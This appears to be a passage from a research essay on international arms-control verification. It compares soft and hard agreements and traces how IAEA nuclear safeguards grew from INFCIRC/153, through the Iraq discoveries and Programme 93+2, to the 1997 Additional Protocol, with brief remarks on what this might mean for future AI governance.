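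The negotiators succeeded by changing what inspectors would see, not by asking for half as much access. Low-intrusion work in which technical staff develop such instruments together may therefore widen the range of acceptable inspections, even if it doesn't change anyone's political intentions. An impartial agency might achieve something similar by seeing everything and reporting only whether a state had complied. Coe and Vaynman also suggest this remedy but warn that both sides would have to trust the agency. The spies among the inspectors in Iraq show how an agency can lose that trust.

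This evidence relies heavily on what officials said about the dangers of inspection, and officials can use secrecy as an excuse. In the 1980s Soviet leaders concluded that their generals opposed inspection mostly to hide waste and incompetence. If they were right, some of the fears the British Admiralty expressed fifty years earlier may also have had more to do with embarrassment than with defence.

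The naval treaties raise another doubt, because accounts of them differ considerably. Coe and Vaynman take the treaties as evidence that governments could manage without inspectors. In their 1996 paper, Downs and colleagues stress the cheating. The Japanese cruiser *Atago* was 20% heavier than announced, two American carriers exceeded their limit by about 3,000 tons, and one historian believes that the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Spies could count battleships more easily than they could estimate their weight. The treaties still held down spending on large warships for more than a decade.

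Some substitutes for inspection work well. Once satellites could count missile silos, the superpowers made their 1972 agreement without inspectors, and few people would call that a failure. Monitoring without inspectors works best for large objects that have no civilian counterpart. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit in this way than cyber weapons, and between the world wars governments struggled to tell an aircraft factory's civilian output from its military potential. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that governments don't want arms control to restrict valuable civilian uses of the same technology. AI combines these difficulties, because a data centre may serve both hospitals and weapons designers, and it holds commercial secrets as well as military ones.

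### Hard and soft agreements

Scholars of international law have studied a related choice between "hard" and "soft" agreements. A hard agreement sets precise duties and authorizes an outside body to monitor them or settle disputes, while a soft one lacks some or all of these features. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argued in an influential 2000 article that outside monitoring makes it harder for a state to interpret its duties to suit itself. This makes the state's promises more credible but also makes governments reluctant to agree.

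The reluctance varies from state to state. Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, expects the states with the deepest commitments under a treaty to be the least likely to join it. He adds that powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking, so a treaty's commitments may be deeper for weak members than for strong ones. This is discouraging for AI because the countries with the most important data centres are also the best placed to weaken an inspection clause.

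A soft agreement may also be what its members want. Companies often sign a nonbinding letter of intent before a contract, but they rarely leave an important final deal unenforceable. Governments routinely do, according to Guzman and Meyer (2010) in *International Soft Law*. Sometimes they only need a common rule that nobody would gain by breaking. They may also choose soft law because punishing a breach would hurt both sides, or because they expect to revise the rules soon. An arrangement made for these reasons is complete when governments sign it, so it would be a mistake to wait for it to become binding.

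Nonbinding agreements have sometimes led to binding ones, but not always. Raustiala notes that the binding human rights conventions arguably built on the nonbinding Universal Declaration of 1948. The political agreement that European and North American governments reached at Helsinki in 1975 led to a permanent organisation, but that organisation still relied on nonbinding commitments thirty years later.

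Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles on environmental treaty ratification*, tracked 162 countries and 220 environmental treaties from 1950 to 2000, recording each year whether a country ratified a treaty still open to it. They classed a treaty as hard if it had at least two of three features: numerical targets, provisions for monitoring or enforcement, and a dispute procedure. The 1992 climate convention counts as soft because it has only a dispute procedure. The Kyoto Protocol, which set emission targets under that convention, has all three features.

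Hard treaties cut the odds that a country would ratify in a given year by almost 24%. A country with a 5% chance of ratifying a soft treaty each year would have about a 3.8% chance of ratifying a hard one. Over twenty years, its chance of ratifying would be 54% instead of 64%. Countries were more likely to ratify if the treaty offered them financial or technical help, and much more likely if many others had already ratified. Hard treaties seem to delay ratification more than they prevent it.

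Democracies may be especially cautious about firm commitments. *The Self-Selection of Democracies into Treaty Design* (Böhmelt and Butkutė, 2017) found that environmental treaties with a larger share of democratic members were less likely to be hard law. Böhmelt and Butkutė argue that elected leaders avoid making clear promises because they have more to fear from voters if they break them. If this carries over to AI, a group of like-minded democracies might not be the keen founding members that Downs and his co-authors have in mind.

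*Do Binding Beat Nonbinding Agreements?* (Köppel and Sprinz, 2019) compared fifteen binding and nine nonbinding agreements on European rivers that cross borders. It found that from 1990 to 2007, the binding agreements improved water quality and the nonbinding ones had no detectable effect. The study measured pollution near the border by how much oxygen microbes used to break down waste, and it accounted for differences between rivers and the general improvement over time.

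Köppel and Sprinz cite a 1998 study by Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff which found instead that soft law changed behaviour more than binding treaties did. Their own result also has a weakness. When they accounted for new water treatment plants, they lost nearly half of their data, and the most precise binding agreements then appeared to make water quality worse.

Neither of the large comparisons can show whether a soft agreement leads to a hard one. Spilker and Koubi treat a framework convention and its later protocol as unrelated treaties, so a country that ratified both the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol appears twice. In Köppel and Sprinz's data, only one river basin, the Danube, began with a nonbinding agreement. Binding agreements seemed to work as well there as elsewhere, but a single basin can't show whether the nonbinding start helped them, delayed them or had no effect.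 A proper test would take similar problems, some that began with a soft agreement and some that began without one, follow them for several decades, and count how many in each group ended up with inspectors.

Without such a test, supporters of either thesis can cite the same membership numbers. An advocate of gradual progress will say that soft agreements bring in members who would have refused a hard one. A sceptic will reply that those members joined because the agreement was soft and will vote to keep it soft.

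### How the easier arrangement could block the harder one

A modest arrangement could itself make inspection less likely in at least three ways.

Modest cooperation may relieve the political pressure for more intrusive measures. After an accident or a scandal, voters and legislators will briefly accept burdens they would normally refuse. A government that dislikes inspectors can use that period to set up a reporting scheme, present it as the solution and wait for attention to move elsewhere. By the time the scheme's weaknesses are obvious, voters and legislators are no longer willing to accept those burdens.

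But inspection usually takes longer to negotiate than public attention lasts, so the realistic alternative to a modest scheme may be nothing. A body that reports every year can also revive pressure for inspection, especially if it is free to say that governments are doing too little. Its reports are less likely to have this effect when governments control the wording. Historians could look for cases in which officials rejected a specific inspection proposal by saying that an existing body already dealt with the problem. The proposal must have been under discussion at the time, because otherwise there was no inspection for the modest scheme to replace.

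People who run or comply with a modest arrangement may also come to depend on it. A secretariat that relies on voluntary reports has reason to fear that requesting access would end them. Companies that have paid for one disclosure system will not want to pay for another. Diplomats who know the existing forum well may prefer it to one dominated by weapons inspectors.

International officials often want a larger role, as the neofunctionalists pointed out, and some have the means to get it. Guzman and Meyer describe how tribunals and international organisations publish interpretations of treaty rules. These are mostly nonbinding, but they change what all members of the treaty expect of each other, including members that would have voted against the change. Governments that want deeper cooperation sometimes create such bodies to avoid needing every state's consent. Because this method requires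 a binding rule to interpret, it could expand a treaty with one vague but binding duty and an active committee, but not a voluntary reporting scheme.

Finally, governments can forum-shop, taking an issue to whichever international body has the most convenient rules. Once an undemanding forum exists, a state can take part in it conscientiously and decline an invitation to a stricter one. Its absence from the stricter forum is then less embarrassing, and the states that want inspection lose some of their leverage.

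States willing to accept inspection can also choose their forum. If consensus rules stop them from strengthening one body, they can found another and admit members on their own terms, a strategy that Downs and his co-authors describe. A second forum therefore hinders inspection mainly when the reluctant states are the ones that need inspecting. In trade or pollution control, willing states can often make progress without the reluctant ones, but in a contest over weapons or advanced AI, if one powerful state stays in the less demanding forum, the others may refuse to open their own sites.

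## How did nuclear safeguards reach the Additional Protocol?

Nuclear diplomacy began with a proposal for highly intrusive international control. On 14 June 1946, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the US plan for atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. The Baruch Plan called for an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mining to the production of bomb material, and would license and inspect all others.

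The plan built on a State Department report from that March, whose drafters included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. They doubted that inspectors could police plants that governments ran, because a plant built for electricity could switch to making bomb material. If the international authority alone could run such plants, inspectors would have a simpler job, since any national plant they found would be illegal.

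Baruch said the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and that no government should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the bomb first and introducing controls afterwards. On 30 December the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and the talks had stalled by the time it tested its own bomb in August 1949.

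### Wide access on paper

President Dwight Eisenhower asked for much less in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He suggested that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would store it and distribute it for electricity, medicine and farming. The contributions could start small. He saw an advantage in letting governments begin without the friction and suspicion that a worldwide inspection system would cause. The incremental thesis recommends this kind of start.

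The IAEA's Statute contained a strong inspection clause. Governments approved the Statute on 23 October 1956, and it took effect on 29 July 1957. Article XII gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involved safeguarded material or equipment. The agency could also examine plant designs and demand operating records.

In practice, Article XII applied to very little. It covered only projects the agency supported and other activities that the states concerned asked it to safeguard. The agency never became the fuel bank Eisenhower had imagined, because the United States and other suppliers preferred to provide reactors and fuel directly, on their own terms. India had objected during the drafting that safeguards would bind countries that needed outside help but not self-sufficient ones.

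The agency's Board agreed on the first general safeguards rules in 1961, for reactors with a thermal output below 100 megawatts, and extended them to larger reactors in 1964. In 1965 it replaced them with Information Circular 66, known as INFCIRC/66. It extended the new rules to plants that reprocess spent fuel in 1966, and to plants that make new fuel in 1968.

An INFCIRC/66 agreement covers only the items it lists, such as an imported reactor and its fuel. A state could therefore build a second reactor itself and run it without inspections. However, inspectors could have extensive access to the listed plants. According to *International Safeguards*, a summary of old and new measures, the agency could inspect continuously at any reprocessing plant able to handle more than five kilograms of material a year.

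### All the material, but only at agreed points

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It required every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. This was a much larger commitment than any under INFCIRC/66, and industrial countries without nuclear weapons worked hard to limit what it would involve.

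West Germany pressed hardest for limits, and Japan, Italy and others shared its concerns. Their companies feared that inspectors would learn trade secrets, while competitors in the nuclear-weapon states would escape the burden. Scientists at the Karlsruhe research centre in West Germany proposed that inspectors measure material at a few "strategic points" as it flowed through a plant, using instruments where possible, so that they would not need to see the rest of the plant. The phrase "strategic points" went into the treaty's preamble. The American and British governments also promised in December 1967 to accept safeguards on their own civilian plants.

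A committee open to all IAEA members drafted the standard agreement between June 1970 and March 1971, and the Board approved it that April as INFCIRC/153. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010) describes it as a compromise among states that disagreed about how intrusive inspections should be. The agreement's opening paragraphs give the agency the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful use, but the detailed procedures that follow give it much more limited powers.

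On routine visits, inspectors could go only to strategic points in facilities that the state had declared. The agreement also capped the time they could spend there. For a reprocessing plant, the cap was 30√E person-days a year, where E is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is larger, in kilograms of plutonium. Quadrupling the plutonium from 400 to 1,600 kilograms therefore only doubled the cap, from 600 to 1,200 person-days.

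The agency also received little information about anything other than nuclear material. States did not have to report research that used no nuclear material, or their trade in specialised equipment. Full accounting began only when uranium was pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. A government had to send the design of a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, but in practice some sent it only 30 days before, when the plant might already be complete.

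INFCIRC/153 offered a way around these limits. If the agency judged its information inadequate, it could request a special inspection at other locations, and the Board could demand access that it considered "essential and urgent". A refusal could go to the Security Council. But officials came to see special inspections as confrontational, and before 1993 the agency had carried out only one, at the request of Romania's new government, which wanted to clear up what its predecessor had done.

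The agency therefore concentrated on whether a state's declaration was correct, meaning that all the declared material was still there, and paid little attention to whether the declaration was complete. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that officials tacitly relied on national intelligence services to find any secret plants and tell the agency where they were.

### What inspectors found in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and had a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Its main nuclear research centre, Tuwaitha, had hundreds of buildings, but before 1991 inspectors had access to only four places there: two reactors, a store for fresh fuel and a small pilot plant for making fuel. Richard Hooper, an IAEA official who took part in fifteen inspections in Iraq, describes this in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by PNNL, an American national laboratory.

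In neighbouring buildings, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium from uranium that they had secretly irradiated. They had also tested machines that used powerful magnets to enrich uranium, and developed a component for a bomb. Iraq had larger plants elsewhere, including one at Tarmiya for magnetic enrichment.

Much of this broke Iraq's safeguards agreement, but some did not. Iraq produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at Al Qaim without having to tell the agency, because the concentrate was not pure enough for full accounting. Iraq had no firm duty to report several large plants under construction, since no nuclear material was due there within 180 days. Foreign companies also sold Iraq centrifuge parts and power supplies, and had no duty to inform the agency.

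The discovery followed Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War. On 3 April 1991 the Security Council adopted Resolution 687, which required Iraq to give up its weapons programmes and gave the IAEA far wider rights there than any safeguards agreement did. Inspectors could go anywhere in the country at any time. The first team arrived in mid-May under Demetrius Perricos, a safeguards official who had worked for the agency since 1972.

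Foreign intelligence agencies had directed the team to Tarmiya, although the agencies expected it to contain centrifuges. Iraqi officials said the site was an ordinary chemical plant. The inspectors took photographs back to Vienna, where a veteran of the American wartime bomb programme sorted them into two piles. From what he had seen at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, he recognised one building as a place to enrich uranium to about 5% and the other as a place to enrich it further.

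In June a second team chased trucks that were leaving a site with equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired at the inspectors, but the team's pictures showed a huge circular magnet of the kind used in such enrichment. When the third team arrived in early July, Iraq admitted in a new declaration what Tarmiya was for. The sixth inspection, guided by another tip, found extensive documents on bomb design.

The inspectors also took swipe samples, wiping surfaces with cloth so that laboratories could analyse individual particles. National intelligence services had used the method before, but the IAEA had not. A few particles could show that someone had enriched uranium or separated plutonium nearby, even if the equipment had since been removed.

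Iraq showed how much inspectors can find with unlimited access and good intelligence. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the same tip about Tarmiya would have helped a year earlier, because the IAEA would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection.

### One state opens its sites and another refuses

South Africa gave inspectors similar access voluntarily. It joined the NPT on 10 July 1991 and concluded its safeguards agreement on 16 September, according to an IAEA booklet. It had already dismantled its nuclear weapons but did not mention them. The agency's General Conference asked inspectors to check that South Africa had declared all its nuclear material.

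Inspectors found a nuclear test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, under a concrete pad used for vehicle maintenance, and an abandoned laboratory for nuclear experiments just outside the fence of the Pelindaba research site. These discoveries and some gaps in the accounts put pressure on the South African government. In 1993 it disclosed that it had built six bombs and invited the agency to verify that they had been dismantled.

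Inspectors then visited any location they considered relevant and interviewed former managers and workers. They found no sign that South Africa was hiding material. The case gave the agency practice in checking whether a country's declaration was complete, but this government had already decided to give up its weapons.

In North Korea, the agency had to use its existing powers against a government that resisted. The country's safeguards agreement took effect on 10 April 1992, and inspectors began visiting its nuclear complex at Yongbyon soon afterwards. North Korea said it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but samples from its reprocessing plant indicated several operations. The United States supplied satellite images of two buildings that appeared to hold radioactive waste, which could have helped inspectors work out how much plutonium North Korea really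 had.

North Korea refused access, saying both buildings were military. Hans Blix, the agency's Director General, formally requested a special inspection. When North Korea refused again, he showed the Board the satellite images, a kind of evidence it had never looked at before. In February 1993 the Board demanded access. North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board reported the country to the Security Council. Talks with the United States led in October 1994 to a deal that froze the Yongbyon plants under IAEA supervision, but the inspectors still did not get into the two buildings.

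The old system had detected the false declaration, partly because the suspect buildings were next to declared ones. It failed to make North Korea open the suspect buildings, and no new inspection rule could have changed that. But the episode gave governments a reason to want access that the agency could request without first accusing a state of cheating.

### Programme 93+2

Blix began asking for stronger safeguards in 1991. He wanted more information, more access and a direct route to the Security Council. The Board started with steps that needed no new legal powers. In February 1992 it reaffirmed the right to special inspections, but said it expected them only "on rare occasions". It also called on states to send preliminary designs for a nuclear plant as soon as they decided to build it.

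Governments found it harder to agree on a plan for reporting nuclear trade. In January 1992 the IAEA secretariat proposed that states report their production and trade in nuclear material and sensitive equipment, and that inspectors check whether imported equipment was where it should be. Governments complained about the cost and doubted that the checks would work. By February 1993 the plan had shrunk to a voluntary scheme for reporting trade in nuclear material and exports of listed equipment, with no right of inspection.

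By late 1999, 52 states had taken part in the scheme, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1999). Negotiators wrote part of it into the Additional Protocol as a legal duty and kept most of its limits. The voluntary scheme therefore gave them text to copy and a precedent for not requiring more of states.

In September 1992 Blix consulted a standing group of safeguards experts from member states. Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* stresses the group's suggestion that the agency use environmental sampling routinely. The group also proposed using more outside information and borrowing methods from the new Chemical Weapons Convention. It thought the agency might reduce some routine inspections in return for a better chance of finding secret plants. When the Board discussed the report in 1993, Germany worried that the agency would come to look like an international police force, and India had a similar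 fear.

That December the secretariat launched Programme 93+2 to assess the financial, legal and technical aspects of the experts' proposals. Its name came from its two-year schedule, which officials had set with the NPT's 1995 review conference in mind. Hooper managed it with a staff of six task officers. By February 1995 the programme had arranged trials of environmental sampling in twelve countries.

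The Board then had to decide how much the agency could do under existing agreements. Spain argued in March 1995 that governments could interpret INFCIRC/153 in light of its purpose, and perhaps settle the matter with a declaration. Egypt wanted a restrictive reading. The secretariat replied that each safeguards agreement was a contract with a particular state, so the agency could not reinterpret it alone. States could voluntarily allow extra measures, but could also withdraw permission.

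In May 1995 the secretariat divided the measures into two parts. Part 1 contained those that it believed it could adopt immediately:

- environmental sampling wherever inspectors already had access
- unannounced routine inspections at strategic points
- cameras and other instruments that send data to the agency remotely
- wider use of published information and information from other states

Part 2 contained the measures that needed new authority. States would describe nuclear research that used no nuclear material, factories that made specialised equipment, and every building on a nuclear site, and inspectors could visit these places. The Board accepted the plan for Part 1 in June 1995, and the secretariat began drafting a protocol for Part 2.

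Lawyers still argue about this division. Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014), a post on a legal blog, argues that the record supports a narrow view of the agency's older powers. Laura Rockwood, formerly the agency's chief safeguards lawyer, has argued for a broader one. The decision to write a new legal text suggests that governments thought the agency needed one. But in March 1995 the Board had restated that safeguards under the existing agreements should check that states' declarations were complete as well as correct.

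### Bargaining over the protocol

The United States wanted the Board to approve the secretariat's draft in June 1996, but most other members wanted a committee to go through it first. That committee, known as "Committee 24", held four sessions, in July and October 1996 and January and April 1997. An American government account reproduced by the Acronym Institute gives a total of 55 meetings. The Board approved the result, INFCIRC/540, on 15 May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* attributes this speed to the committee starting with a fairly complete draft.

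Governments complained most often that the rules would not apply equally, as India had in the 1950s. At the Board's June 1996 meeting, 28 of the 32 states that spoke mentioned this complaint. Countries without nuclear weapons did not want to accept another burden while the nuclear-weapon states accepted none. India and Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT, were just as determined to keep the new measures away from their programmes.

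Belgium proposed the basis of a settlement in October 1996. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in a second volume of the same *Review*, trace how this proposal became the protocol's foreword. States with comprehensive safeguards agreements would accept all the measures or none, while nuclear-weapon states would choose the ones they considered useful. The United States agreed to accept every measure but kept the right to exclude activities for national security reasons. China and Russia accepted only the measures that could provide information about nuclear work in states without nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues believe the Board could not have approved the protocol without these offers. The strongest states still committed to less than the others, as Raustiala would expect.

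Industry was another source of resistance. Brazil said that one of its installations bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, most of which also had other business, and that no country would let inspectors into all of them. The secretariat replied that it did not expect to visit manufacturers. Under the final text, inspectors can visit manufacturers only to resolve a question or an inconsistency.

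The secretariat dropped several ideas before the committee met. Early drafts required states to describe commercial and military activities near nuclear sites, as well as nuclear research at universities. The United States also wanted states to report "dual-use" equipment, which has both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses, but this was dropped too. Hooper recalls that much of the equipment in Iraq's secret programme was dual-use, so the negotiators knowingly left a gap that Iraq had exploited.

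Developing countries worried that the agency would pay for stronger safeguards by cutting technical aid. Other governments pointed to constitutional protections for private property. The committee therefore required governments to make "every reasonable effort" where they might lack the legal power to guarantee access. It also made the agency protect confidential information.

Mayhew thinks the talks succeeded partly because delegates kept political disputes out of technical ones. The official records give that impression, but Rosenthal and colleagues point out that the records are summaries and omit many private negotiations. Politics did matter in Germany's case. The scholar Oliver Meier reports that Germany stalled at first, until a personal call from President Bill Clinton to Chancellor Helmut Kohl changed its position.

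### What the agency gained

| | Before 1991 | Under existing authority, from 1992 | Under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Nuclear material and the plants that hold it | Earlier designs and voluntary trade reports | Every building on a nuclear site, mines, related research and manufacturing, equipment exports and ten-year plans |
| Places open to inspectors | Strategic points in declared plants | The same points, plus checks of plant designs at any stage | Anywhere on a nuclear site, as well as mines, research centres and factories |
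| Notice | Usually a day or a week | None for some routine inspections | 24 hours, or two hours on a site that inspectors are already visiting |
| Environmental sampling | Not in use | Wherever inspectors already had access | Also at other places the agency specifies |
| Protection of secrets | Access limited to strategic points | Unchanged | Managed access |

The expanded declaration describes a country's whole nuclear industry, and the agency can compare it with trade reports, satellite images and scientific papers. For example, the agency would have questions about a factory that makes centrifuge parts for no declared customer, even if the factory held no uranium.

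Inspectors can follow up such questions through "complementary access", the protocol's main addition to routine inspection. On a nuclear site, they may ask to see any building simply to confirm that nothing undeclared is happening there. To visit factories, or research centres without nuclear material, they need a specific question or inconsistency to resolve. They must not visit mechanically or systematically, which reassured governments worried about a large new inspection programme.

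The two-hour rule applies when inspectors are already on a site for an inspection or to check the plant's design, and the notice can be even shorter in exceptional circumstances. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* explains that the agency must give at least 24 hours' notice for other visits. A government could remove documents or small machines in 24 hours, but removing every particle of enriched uranium would be much harder.

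A state may use managed access to protect commercial secrets, safety, security arrangements or information that could help others build weapons. It might cover a control panel, switch off a screen or choose the inspectors' route through a building. The agency must still be able to establish that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Managed access resembles the 1987 compromise over inspecting missile factories.

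The protocol also lets the agency specify any other location in the country, but only to collect environmental samples there. If the government cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency at a neighbouring location or by other means. The Board must approve the technique before the agency can sample over a wide area. The protocol gives inspectors no right to interview anyone, which is less than the Statute seemed to promise in 1957. Hooper considers the chance to question people a major lesson of Iraq.

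These rules would have made a large difference at Tuwaitha. Iraq would have had to describe every building there, and inspectors visiting a reactor could have asked to see the building next door on two hours' notice. The rules would have helped less at Tarmiya, an undeclared site. The agency would first have needed a reason to suspect it, and Iraq would then have had a day's notice and could have offered samples from somewhere nearby.

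## Did earlier safeguards or the Iraqi shock produce the Additional Protocol?

The IAEA had been inspecting nuclear plants for more than thirty years when governments widened its access in 1997. Supporters of the incremental thesis can argue that routine visits got governments used to inspectors, until wider access seemed a small step. Sceptics can reply that little changed until Iraq exposed how much the inspectors were missing and forced governments to act. The two explanations can also be combined: Iraq made governments want wider access, and the agency already had the staff, agreements and committees to arrange it.

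Most of the evidence suggests that routine visits were not making wider access acceptable. If they had been, the agency would probably have used its powers more boldly over time, and the countries that knew its inspectors best would probably have objected least.

### Powers the agency hardly used

The history by Rosenthal and colleagues shows how little the agency did with several powers it already had.

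| Power | Position under the 1971 rules | Practice before Iraq's exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Special inspections | The agency could request them if its information was inadequate | Never imposed on an unwilling state |
| Unannounced inspections | Allowed for some routine visits | Visa rules made surprise difficult |
| Repeated checks of a plant's design | Allowed throughout the plant's life | Rare |
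| Environmental sampling | Allowed, the secretariat argued in 1995, as a form of surveillance | None |
| Press and scientific reports | The agency could collect and analyse them | No systematic review |

The American government account reproduced by the Acronym Institute also lists special inspections and sampling as existing rights that could have improved the system. Assessing a country's nuclear programme as a whole was another improvement, and it needed no extra access. The secretariat had assessed each plant separately and did not plan to change this until the 1990s. The change was the most significant one made under existing authority, according to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*.

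Years of routine seem to have made the agency's staff cautious. Richard Hooper, the manager of Programme 93+2, recalls in his PNNL interview that officials thought they should avoid "at all costs" a reprimand from the Board for overreaching. The secretariat's detailed arrangements had even narrowed the rules, letting states leave less refined uranium out of their first reports although they had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. *Transforming IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Culture* (Findlay, 2021) considers whether organisational culture helped to cause the failure in Iraq, alongside political, institutional and technical factors.

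The agency did occasionally press for more. Demetrius Perricos told PNNL that around 1980 he and several colleagues got Pakistan to accept wider camera surveillance because Pakistan did not want its problems with the agency to pile up. But wider surveillance in a plant that inspectors already visited could not help them find a secret plant.

Governments that were used to inspectors were not easy to persuade either. Germany, Belgium and Japan all had nuclear industries under inspection, and all three resisted parts of the new system. In 1992 Japan opposed a plan for reporting equipment because the plan went beyond the 1971 rules and would require significant changes to national law. Canada told the Board in 1996 that stronger safeguards were good for industry, but it fought hard to keep tritium, a material used in some nuclear weapons, off one of the protocol's reporting lists.

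Routine inspection did make a bargain possible, because it was an existing burden that could be reduced. Several of these governments wanted fewer routine visits in return for accepting the new measures, and the secretariat promised that savings on routine checks would cover the agency's extra costs. Hooper calls this promise a political decision and doubts that anyone believed it.

### What the agency contributed

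The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections in Iraq and then drafted the protocol, so the same body did take the next step. But it had to secure its role in the inspections, and Hans Blix sent Perricos and the agency's legal director, Mohamed ElBaradei, to New York to do so while American officials were drafting the ceasefire resolution.

The agency's main advantage was its trained inspectors. Perricos insisted on running operations from the safeguards department, whose inspectors could measure nuclear material and knew how to work as a team. He and his colleagues told Blix they could leave for Iraq in two weeks. The United Nations Special Commission, a new body created to deal with Iraq's other banned weapons, then had only three or four staff.

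The agency's existing agreements also helped, because negotiators could write the protocol as a supplement to them. Governments largely assumed that the agency needed new authority. This spared them a long argument about which measures it could already take, according to a passage from Rosenthal and colleagues that Arms Control Law quotes. The secretariat wrote the first three of the protocol's six full drafts, and the committee's chairman wrote the rest.

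The new methods drew less on earlier safeguards. Hooper considers environmental sampling the most important technical measure ever introduced into safeguards, and it came from outside the agency. He had worked on statistics for it at Hanford, an American nuclear site, before he moved to Vienna. Sampling succeeded in Iraq, but the Board insisted that the mission there was disarmament and "not safeguards", so the secretariat had to run separate trials before sampling could be put to ordinary use. The agency's existing relations with member states presumably made those trials easier to arrange.

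Blix's expert group also looked outside the agency when it borrowed rules on managed access from the Chemical Weapons Convention. India objected that the convention was too new, and Mexico objected that it concerned a different field. The convention's inspectors had not yet started work, so the experts were borrowing from a legal text with no record of how it worked in practice.

Some of the preparation, such as the talks on reporting lists that Mayhew (2023) describes, started before Programme 93+2 but after the discoveries in Iraq, which negotiators often cited. France, for example, told the Board in February 1992 that events in Iraq might have been avoided if the agency had received reports on uranium concentrate.

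### Other possible causes

The discoveries depended on Iraq's military defeat. Hirsch (2004) notes that the weapons programme was far more advanced than almost anyone had suspected, and the ceasefire terms let inspectors find it. A weapons expert who later joined the Iraq team calls those terms "dream conditions" and believes no country would accept them unless forced to. Rosenthal and colleagues add that defeat left Iraq unable to influence the agency's discussions. But Iraq's defeat can't explain why other countries, which had not been defeated and could have refused the protocol, agreed to negotiate it.

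The end of the Cold War probably helped. The Soviet Union voted for the ceasefire resolution, and in 1992 Russia told the Board that wider reporting would "unquestionably" help detect secret work. The following year the expert group cited governments' greater openness elsewhere. But Washington and Moscow had also cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and the agency began a major review of its safeguards only after the discoveries in Iraq. Rosenthal and colleagues don't list the end of the Cold War among the reasons for the talks' success. They do list South Africa's entry into the NPT in 1991 and China's and France's in 1992, which the better political climate may have encouraged.

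NPT members had to decide in 1995 whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period, and the secretariat wanted to finish Programme 93+2 before they met. This deadline gave governments a reason to show that the treaty's inspections could be improved. But the members extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995, more than a year before formal negotiation of the protocol began. The deadline seems to have affected the timetable more than the outcome, and Rosenthal and colleagues do not include it in their list.

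The evidence is much stronger that American leadership helped produce the Additional Protocol. IAEA records show that 61 states attended the negotiating committee's first meeting in July 1996. Hooper says many delegations had expected to spend the first week on procedure and were not ready to discuss the text. He describes the October session as "disastrous" for the secretariat, which began to doubt that there would be an agreement.

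That changed after Clinton's call to Kohl. The heads of the American and German delegations quietly visited other governments without the secretariat's knowledge. Hooper recalls that in January, whenever one of the two raised a problem, the other would propose wording to solve it. By the end of the month the committee had a text that almost everyone could accept.

Rosenthal and colleagues call American leadership "essential", but the US Department of Energy paid for their history, and both Hooper and Norman Wulf, the head of the American delegation, reviewed drafts of it. However, Meier's separate account of German policy also treats Clinton's call as decisive.

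The United States had less control over the contents, and it failed to get dual-use equipment included. In 1991 it had advised that the agency should make full use of special inspections.

### Great-power interest or the agency's own authority?

Some accounts emphasise what powerful governments wanted. Arms Control Law's *A Response to Laura Rockwood* (2014) describes a Board shocked by Iraq that followed the American lead. Rosenthal and colleagues observe that the nuclear-weapon states tended to favour the strictest measures, which would not have to apply in full to their own industries. This helps explain why countries without nuclear weapons complained so often about unequal treatment.

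The political scientist Robert Brown gives the agency a larger role in *Controlling the 'Absolute Weapon'* (2012). He argues that steady demand for its services led governments to routinely grant it independence and resources. In his view, this turned the agency from a pawn of the superpowers into a forum for many countries and eventually into an authority whose rules they obey.

Brown's argument is close to the incremental thesis, but he says the agency developed this legitimacy over the two decades before 2012, so most of the growth came after Iraq. The publisher's summary of his book, *Nuclear Authority*, likewise says that critics had once dismissed the agency as ineffectual. Steady demand may explain how the agency consolidated its new powers better than how it got them.

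The Additional Protocol depended on the secretariat's work as well as on the great powers. The secretariat put its first proposals to the Board in November 1991, three months after Blix reported Iraq's breach, and kept the subject on the Board's agenda for more than five years. Without that work, Clinton and Kohl would have had no nearly finished text to rescue.

### Iraq without the agency

If the IAEA had not existed in 1991, the Security Council could still have sent nuclear inspectors to Iraq, as it created the Special Commission for the other weapons. The inspectors would probably have started later and made more mistakes. Extending new inspections to Germany, Japan or Brazil would have been much harder, since there would have been no safeguards agreements to supplement and no Board to approve a draft protocol.

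Governments might have relied on export controls instead of wider inspection. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, supplier countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and published common export rules in 1978. In 1992, after the discoveries in Iraq, they added controls on dual-use goods. India's test also shows that a shock does not always lead to wider inspection, even when an agency already exists. But India was outside the NPT, so stricter inspection of the treaty's members would not have solved the problem.

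Biological weapons are a closer comparison. Iraq had a secret biological programme too, but the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectorate to expand and still has none. This is only weak evidence that an existing agency helped governments respond to Iraq's nuclear programme, because biological work is also harder to monitor than uranium.

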